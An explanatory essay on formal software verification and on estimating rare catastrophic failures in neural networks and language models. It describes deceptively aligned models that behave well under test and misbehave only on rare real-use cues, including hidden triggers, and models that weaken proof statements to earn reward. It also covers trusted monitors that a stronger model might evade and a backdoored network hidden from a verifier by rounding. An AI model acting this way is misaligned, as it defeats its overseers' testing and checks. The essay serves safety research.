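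Six of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which reads the C program and which Leroy had not verified. One made the compiler treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Another tool rejected the faulty instructions before anyone could run them. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though they found bugs in those stages of all the other compilers. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the new version revealed no wrong code.

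The six CPU-years spent testing CompCert with Csmith can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary users, because Csmith generates strange programs unlike the ones they compile. The results do allow a fair comparison, since the same test found bugs in every other compiler tested.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. In one system, for example, a client could insert extra commands into a request, and a crash at the wrong moment could destroy saved data. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools and could let an incorrect program pass.

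| System | Bugs | Location |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | Unverified front end |
| CompCert | 2 | Model of the processor |
| Distributed systems | 11 | Unverified code around the proved part |
| Distributed systems | 3 | Specification |
| Distributed systems | 2 | Verification tools |

Neither group found a case in which proved code broke its specification while the proof's assumptions held.

Proofs that people check by hand are less dependable than those a computer checks. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe a method for showing that messages on a car's internal network always arrive on time. Its creators gave a "proof" in 1994 that a computer would probably have rejected, and engineers used the method for at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The method could have wrongly shown that a late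 message would arrive on time, although the affected systems apparently had enough slack to avoid this.

### From a proof to a probability

A proof rules out a failure if it applies to the real system, so

P(failure) ≤ P(proof does not apply) × P(failure, if it does not apply).

This is the argument-error formula from the collider debate, with the risk set to zero if the argument is sound. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the specification or the hardware model is wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance that the program would then fail on a demand, the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁵ per demand.

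The 1% is hard to justify. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) find it credible that a carefully verified program has between a one in 100 and a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, meaning that it can sometimes fail in a way that matters. The bug studies make this look optimistic, since all three distributed systems and CompCert had bugs. But Littlewood and Rushby were thinking of much simpler programs, with little unverified code around them, and they count only critical failures. Even so, they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

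They also note that a proved program may not be perfect, because its specification may be flawed. A proof is therefore only evidence that the program is perfect, and the assessor has to weigh it with the other evidence.

Their main result concerns a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, where a complicated software system and a simple hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor. Let p be the probability that the complicated channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The reactor is unprotected only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. So

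P(both fail) ≤ P(complicated channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p × q.

Two programs' failure rates can't simply be multiplied to get the chance that both fail, because programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. But whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, so knowing that it is imperfect doesn't help predict whether the complicated channel will fail on a particular one. The simple channel's probability of imperfection can therefore be multiplied by the complicated channel's failure rate.

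The multiplication requires known values of p and q, and an assessor has only beliefs about them. If the complicated channel fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and may then trust the simple channel less as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both channels, and assuming that the whole system then always fails:

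P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(complicated channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the complicated channel and 10⁻² for the simple one. Adding C to the product of the other two gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering and a more thorough proof lowered the two channel figures to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. A proof of the simple channel can't reduce C if the shared mistake is in the requirements.

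In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two computers that managed the fuel, the one in charge generated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had chosen a poor test of whether a fuel computer was working properly, and that single mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

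Assessors can avoid estimating C. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo proved that they can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that q is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This needs no assumption about how the two beliefs are related. But it leaves up to a 15% chance that the failure probability is higher by some unknown amount, which gives little reassurance about a system that must almost never fail. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the other demanding requirement, that the simple channel be perfect. They let it be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability too small to matter in practice.

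Burns and Littlewood adapted the result to software that runs continuously and must meet deadlines. If the main channel misses one deadline per 1,000 hours and the back-up has a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the failure rate for the pair is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporting the main channel's figure with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 hours of failure-free tests, compared with 46 million hours to test the pair directly. They think the beliefs about the two channels can be independent here, because engineers measure the timing of one channel and calculate the timing of the other. They also assume that the deadlines are right, so the calculation leaves out the most likely shared mistake.

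### Proofs about neural networks

Mobileye's proof of safe driving left out the neural networks that recognise other vehicles. Researchers have had more success proving properties of smaller networks, especially those for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and its designers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn left or right.

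Each network has 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, in which case the neuron is "on", or zero if it isn't. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can analyse. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of these patterns by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

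One property, proved for 42 of the networks, was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when a fast aircraft is flying straight at the drone from between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. At the speeds in the specification, the two would collide in less than a second. The proof therefore rules out one absurd answer in one narrow situation. Even many such proofs would not show that the drone avoids collisions, because that also requires a model of how both aircraft move over time. The method also found inputs on which many of the networks violated another property.

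These proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of terms, and the order can depend on the processor. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verification tool had only just certified as safe from small changes. They then found tiny changes that fooled the running network anyway. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) went further, with a network containing a hidden switch that rounding errors concealed from the verifier. Tools can allow for rounding, but they become slower and give weaker results, and the proof then holds only for the arithmetic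 that the tool assumed.

Verification tools can now handle much larger networks if the property is modest. In 2022 the annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The usual property is local robustness, which means the label stays the same if no pixel in a particular picture changes by more than a small amount. Each picture needs its own proof. Engineers might prove robustness for 900 of 1,000 test pictures, but the provable share among pictures the network processes in use is still a statistical estimate and depends on the operating distribution.

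Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind language models, have covered only much smaller systems or narrower properties. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. That task has an exact definition of a right answer, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful chatbot answer, which is one reason researchers look for statistical bounds on language models instead.

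### Proofs for 123 libraries

Ordinary software has become much easier to verify. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

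The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned 239 existing tests each into a theorem that the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

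Claude also found and patched bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A proof has to cover such a case, even though random tests would almost never reach it.

A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, three times the length of the whole seL4 proof, so people have to rely on the proof checker. Checkers have had bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that users of Lean, another proof language, guard against bugs by having the core of its checker written separately in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Lean users relied on the checker in November 2026 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines. Separately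 written programs can share mistakes, as the students' anti-missile programs did, but a checker's task is small and exact, and a shared mistake would also have to make the checkers accept the particular false step in the proof.

The limited scope of what Claude proved matters more than doubts about the checker. The theorems cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on Intel or ARM processors, where the compiled code is different, so the proofs don't automatically carry over. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the fuzz tests reach. Where Claude had to fix a bug, they cover the fixed version, which may not be the version people use. Anthropic also published specifications of some properties that Claude failed to prove.

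### Why the specification is the hard part

"Does not crash" is a convenient specification because people can check it without knowing what a library is for, but a decompression library could meet it and still return the wrong file every time. seL4's specification covers much more, since it describes what every request to the kernel should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" for claims as different as these, and says the label alone gives little reason for confidence.

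Kleppmann expects software proofs to spread as they become cheaper to produce, partly because people can't review all the code AI writes. They would review the specification instead, but a specification that covers everything users care about can be long and hard to judge. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, although no one has proved it. But for most software, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone has to write the specification first, and designers can't anticipate everything users will do.

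AI models can write specifications too, but the checker can't verify that they are right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives several examples. In one, researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same set of tests, the best AI models' descriptions were almost always grammatical but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

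In another example, the researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated it into Lean but made x a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the condition can never hold, and anything follows from a condition that never holds. Lean therefore accepts the translation as a theorem, even though the original statement is false. Developers who reward an AI model for finished proofs may teach it to weaken statements in this way when the original is false or too hard to prove.

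Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the parts of it that still need experts. But the earlier bug studies support their view, since errors in the specification and the model of the machine caused real bugs even when experts wrote both. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, similarly requires developers to justify their formal models.

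The best way to prevent mismatches between the model and the real program is to translate the code into the proof language by fixed rules and prove those rules correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. Running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results takes less work. This finds many mismatches, but it is testing, so confidence that the proof applies to the real program again depends on how many inputs the engineers tried and how they chose them.

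### Requiring proof of powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring proof that powerful AI is safe, and they would rely on AI to write the verified programs. Their proposal is more practical if machines can write proofs easily.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, proposes a broader version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may prove that harm is impossible or give an upper bound on the probability of harm. The framework therefore allows low-probability estimates, provided that they follow from an explicit model that others can inspect.

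In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. An engineer can prove that a program never sends a certain command, but proving that a robot never hurts anyone requires a model of the robot, the room and the people in it. For the gravest dangers, no one is close to being able to build such a model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need to predict its effects in the human body, which biologists can't do in nearly enough detail. Someone would also have to measure the state of the world accurately enough to start the calculation.

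Dickson also argued that proofs about physical objects are hard to share. Anyone with a copy of seL4 and its proof can run the checker, but a proof that a car will stop in time depends on the state of its brakes, so someone has to keep inspecting the car. He doubted that AI progress would solve these problems soon enough. AI has since made the proofs themselves much easier to produce, but this doesn't resolve his objections, which were mainly about modelling and measurement.

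Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a model need not be exact. Engineers already use cautious simplifications, such as Mobileye's assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake, and a probabilistic world model can include uncertainty about its own details. This reply is reasonable for a system with a narrow task, such as controlling a power station, where engineers know most of the relevant physics. It is much weaker for an AI that can talk to millions of people or design new molecules, because nobody can list the possible effects, let alone give them probabilities. If a verifier calculates a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something dangerous, most of the risk probably comes from that possible omission.

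Tegmark and Omohundro use the threat of a capable adversary to argue for proof, but that threat also makes an imperfect proof less valuable. When faults meet random inputs, both factors in the formula for a proof can be small, because a gap in the proof rarely leads to a failure. An adversary would search for the gap and use it every time, so P(failure, if the proof does not apply) could be close to one. The safety case would then rest on the probability that the proof applies. The Meltdown researchers found a processor weakness that threatened the memory seL4's proof protected, and exploiting it required no error in the proof.

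## Language models: estimating failures too rare to sample

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never give a catastrophic answer, and ordinary testing can't show that such answers are rare enough. A billion test prompts without a failure would support an upper bound of about three failures per billion. People send language models billions of prompts a day, so that bound still allows several failures daily. Since 2024 a few research groups have tried to estimate lower rates, either by steering their tests towards failures or by calculating the rate from the network's weights.

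### What the detector has to catch

The event must be precisely defined before anyone can estimate its probability. The usual definition comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The center, known as ARC, is a research organisation that works mainly on the theory of making AI safe. Its definition combines a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which labels each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The target is

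P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must not happen even once. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that suggests an action causing large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Under this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but not catastrophic.

ARC assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe the model might produce, and that a useful model can almost entirely avoid setting it off. Nobody knows how to build such a detector. ARC's default plan is for a weaker, trusted AI to examine the stronger model's proposals. The weaker AI would get more time, could question the stronger model about details and run its own experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand.

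A detector that misses most catastrophes could still be useful. Suppose that it catches at least a share r of every kind of catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(alarm) / r.

If r is one in 1,000, a developer claiming a catastrophe rate below 10⁻⁹ has to show that alarms are rarer than 10⁻¹². But if the detector can never detect some kind of catastrophe, r is zero for that kind and the alarm rate sets no limit on how often it happens. A model much more capable than its detector might select exactly that kind. A detector that often mislabels harmless outputs has the opposite problem, because its false alarms would far outnumber the rare real ones.

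If developers had a good detector, they could also run it on every output and block the catastrophic ones. ARC assumes this would cost too much, and notes that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

### A model that misbehaves only on rare cues

Developers currently rely on adversarial training. A team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on those inputs. This fixes only the failures that the team finds, and users may later search harder than the team did.

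ARC is most concerned about deceptively aligned models, which have harmful aims but behave well whenever their input looks like a test. If such a model acts on those aims only when its input strongly suggests real use, and those inputs almost never appear in tests, it will pass any feasible amount of testing.

Even a very careful deceptive model should occasionally mistake a test for real use. Suppose it does so once in a trillion test inputs. Ten billion tests would have only a 1% chance of exposing it. A harmless model should have a far lower probability of catastrophe, because catastrophic actions are complicated and very unlikely to happen by accident. If that probability were 10⁻³⁰, developers could tell the two models apart even if their estimates were wrong by a factor of a million. They could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, without ever finding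 an input that triggered the behaviour.

Detecting deception in this way only involves noticing that one probability is suspiciously high, which is easier than showing that it is low, as a safety case must.

### Importance sampling in small transformers

Importance sampling means drawing rare cases more often than they occur, then reweighting them to recover their true probability. Suppose that a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which appears independently in one prompt in 10,000. The failure rate is 10⁻⁸. A tester who puts each word into half of the test prompts will see a failure in a quarter of them. Each failing prompt is then (0.5 / 10⁻⁴)² = 25 million times as common as in real use, so the tester divides by that number:

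0.25 / 25,000,000 = 10⁻⁸.

A few dozen tests do the work of hundreds of millions, provided that the tester knows which words to add.

Wu and Hilton tested whether a program could find such words automatically. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by modern standards. A "failure" meant the model ranked one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each of eight kinds of input, such as random English words or computer code, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured those probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

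One of the paper's two importance-sampling methods calculates how much each input token tends to raise the target's score, and favours the tokens that raise it most. It treats each position in the prompt separately, so it can miss the effects of tokens in combination. The other method takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score. The first method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

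Both methods have to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which is not always feasible. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code. But the outputs look random, so the probability of any one code is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

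### Extrapolating from the network's activity

ARC therefore also wants methods that don't need an example of the failure. Activation extrapolation runs the network on ordinary inputs, records its internal activations, fits a probability distribution to them and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare event.

In the simplest version, Wu and Hilton recorded how far the target token's score fell short of the winning score and fitted a bell curve to the shortfall. This did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The tails of a bell curve are very sensitive to small errors in the fit. For example, if the target wins only when the score is at least six standard deviations above its average, the curve gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the fitted one, the probability is about 25 times higher.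 The real shortfall also may not follow a bell curve.

The better version splits the network's final activity into two parts and pairs each observed first part with each observed second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial cases. The method performed better than the bell curve but worse than importance sampling. It assumes the two parts are independent, which can bias the estimate if they are not.

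The ranking of these methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton gave an estimate q of a true probability p the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and several methods often returned zero. To address this, the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that a developer wouldn't have those true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, a safety case could contain an estimate of zero that reflected only a failed search.

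That paper proposes a method called splitting. It finds, for example, the tenth of cases closest to failure, generates more cases like them, finds the closest tenth of those, and continues. After nine stages, multiplying the fractions gives a probability of one in a billion. The stages need not be independent, because each fraction is the probability of getting further given that a case has already got so far. But the cases are generated from a fitted model of the network's activity, so a poor fit still biases the result. Splitting often beat the pairing method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the pairing method could win because its estimates tended to be too high.

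### Sampling from an unsafe version of a chatbot

Real chatbots add another kind of chance by choosing each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving five open models, all trained to be safe, 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get round the training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

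To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They compared the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. The altered model gave harmful answers much more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe one).

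The weights vary wildly if the two models are too different, so the researchers blended the unsafe model with the original and switched to the original partway through an answer. They tuned the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

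In theory this kind of estimate is correct on average, but a developer who runs the method once may get a falsely reassuring number. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and another with probability 10⁻⁴, and the unsafe version often gives the first kind but gives the second only once in 100,000 answers. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will miss the second kind 99% of the time and report about 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low. The other 1% of the time, the tester will see one such answer and report about 10⁻². These results average out to roughly the right number.

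The estimates also depend on how accurately harmful answers are identified. Angell and colleagues used language models to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never answers harmfully will appear to do so at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a different technique from physics. They repeatedly cut off an answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and were more likely to keep the new version if it was closer to the rare behaviour. They tested this on a very small model that writes children's stories, with hard-to-read stories as the rare behaviour.

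### From single prompts to millions of users

A harm rate estimated for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 versions of nearly every request. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of the 25 versions, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. If only one user in 1,000 chose that wording, the average harm rate would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 300,000 times the original estimate.

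The risk from many users therefore depends mostly on the worst prompts they send. If one prompt in a million has a harm rate above some threshold, a test of 10,000 prompts will probably miss them all, while a million user prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. The frequency of these prompts is hard to estimate when no test prompt crosses the threshold.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples, to estimate rare failures. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods bigger than any on record. An analyst can likewise fit a curve to the worst prompts in a test and predict how bad the worst will be among many more prompts. According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones's team showed with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models that estimates from a small set of test prompts could be extrapolated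 to a much larger set.

Jones's team needed a harm rate for every test prompt, but measuring these rates by sampling would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues explain that the team instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, written in advance. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every other harmful answer the model might give. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of the harm rates instead. They accurately predicted the worst cases in 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%.

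That was a short extrapolation, to a set little more than twice as large, and versions of the same request could appear in both parts. A developer might have to extrapolate from thousands of prompts to billions. Extrapolating the curve also relies on the worst prompts causing harm in much the same way as the less harmful ones. A secret trigger phrase would cause harm in a different way, so the curve would not predict it.

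Developers who can't see a model's weights can still estimate rare behaviour if they choose the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens and applied the splitting method to the models' answers. They estimated how often models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 prompts. The probabilities varied greatly with how they generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

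### Calculating the rate without running the network

ARC's longer-term aim is mechanistic estimation, which means calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled runs. For example, if a single artificial neuron receives inputs that follow a standard bell curve, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its output over ten thousand random inputs would typically give that value only to within about 0.006.

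A whole network usually can't be solved exactly, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses approximations. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron in the next layer. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. It tracks the average and spread of the neurons' activity, how pairs of neurons vary together, and further numbers describing how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these numbers makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation.

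To test the method on rare events, the researchers estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The calculation took about as much arithmetic as running a network 5,695 times, and sampling with that many runs can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It still beat the alternatives down to about one in 57 million.

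These networks had random weights, and the method's guarantees don't cover the structure that training gives a network. The method also works less well on deeper networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling on those with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues compared computational requirements by counting arithmetic operations, although other steps currently take up most of the program's running time.

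ARC had already described one way that such calculations can fail. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two agree. The two answers always agree, but a method that can't track how each layer got its answer will treat them as independent coin flips and estimate that they agree half the time. To get this right, the method has to detect that both layers are doing the same computation.

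### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that structure of this kind can always be described well enough to do at least as well as sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any type of network there is an estimation method, and for any particular network of that type there is an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the list of its weights. Given the explanation, the method should take no more time than N ordinary runs and achieve

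(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N,

which is the accuracy that N random runs would give on average. The method also has to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. If a mechanistic method has no explanation of a network and sees it output 1 on each of 100 inputs, it should count only those 100 inputs and assume nothing about the rest. A sampling method would conclude that the network always outputs 1.

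An explanation could meet the requirement as stated just by containing the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A further version requires that someone can find the explanation using about as much computation as training the network took. ARC would consider doubling the training cost a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

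Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, its variance is also about p, so the principle allows an error of up to √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, that error is larger than p, so a method that always answered zero would pass. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. Safety applications depend on ARC being right about this, and the results for random networks are only indirect evidence for it.

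ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the alarm rate is 10⁻¹⁸, and testers can estimate it from about three million samples. As with an airliner's three hydraulic systems, a shared cause could make the true rate far higher. ARC hopes to use the network's structure to show that the conditions are independent. Engineers could not do the same for hydraulic pipes or programmers' errors.

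### What the checks against sampling support

The main experiments compared cheap estimates with much larger samples:

| Work | Networks | Cost of the estimate | Cost of the check | Lowest rates checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with up to four layers | 65,536 runs | 4.3 billion runs | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open chatbots | 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt | 10,000 answers per prompt | About 10⁻⁴ |
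| Wu and colleagues | Random networks | Arithmetic of 5,695 runs | About 17 billion runs in the main experiments | About 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the large samples become unreliable for the rarest events in their range. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so chance can easily make the measured rate wrong by half. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 answers, so their comparison doesn't cover estimates such as 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take hundreds of billions of answers to check.

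When researchers can check an estimate against a large sample, they could also use that sample to measure the failure rate directly. The cheaper method then mainly saves money, which is valuable when a developer has thousands of prompts to assess and can check a few of them. For failures rarer than those checked, the developer has to assume that they arise in the same way as the more common ones. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that occasionally fails to refuse an ordinary harmful request, but much less reasonable for deliberate deception, which might work quite differently and which none of these experiments included.

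Ordinary testing can limit the error if the estimation method is wrong. Suppose a method gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹², but there is a 1% chance it has overlooked some kind of failure. If the model has had little testing, the overlooked failure might happen once in a million prompts, making the overall probability about 10⁻⁸. If the model has also passed a billion tests, the overlooked failure probably happens less than about three times in a billion prompts, and the overall probability falls to around 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Using the estimate and the tests together supports a rate about 100 times lower than testing alone, but only if the 1% is justified and the tests resemble real use. Experiments so far have established neither for a large commercial model.

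### Proofs that harm is possible

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained a mathematical guarantee about a chatbot's harm rate, but it is a lower bound. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, and each answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Their program follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total leaves out any harmful answers it hasn't found, so it can't exceed the true harm rate. If the program chooses branches poorly, the bound is still valid but very low.

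In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, supposedly for peaceful and authorised use. Tree search and ordinary sampling were each limited to 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling produced only about a dozen complete answers, none of which the detector flagged, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the harm rate was 0 to 26.4%. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a similar request to Llama 3.2, the proven minimum was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper confidence limit from sampling was 5.2%.

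A safety case needs an upper bound on the probability of failure. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds a regulator's limit, but even a very low one can't prove that the model meets it. A program can establish a lower bound by finding a few harmful branches of the tree, but to prove an upper bound of one in a million with the same tree, it would have to examine harmless answers that together account for 99.9999% of the probability. If a 128-token answer had just two equally likely choices at each step, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ answers to examine.

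Each bound also covers only one prompt and only what the detector counts as harm. In the explosives experiments, the detector was a list of three chemical names, so an answer that warned against handling one of them would have counted as harmful. People have to judge whether such a list represents harm, because the proof doesn't establish that.

### Real inputs and hidden cues

David Matolcsi, who took part in ARC's early research on these estimates, has raised two objections to the programme. One is that real inputs contain unknown correlations. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by choosing every token in their test prompts independently, which real users don't do. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt has two features, each of which appears once in a million prompts. If the features are independent, the failure rate is 10⁻¹². If one unusual type of document always contains both, the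 rate could be as high as 10⁻⁶. Even a perfect understanding of the network wouldn't reveal this correlation, because it is a property of the prompts.

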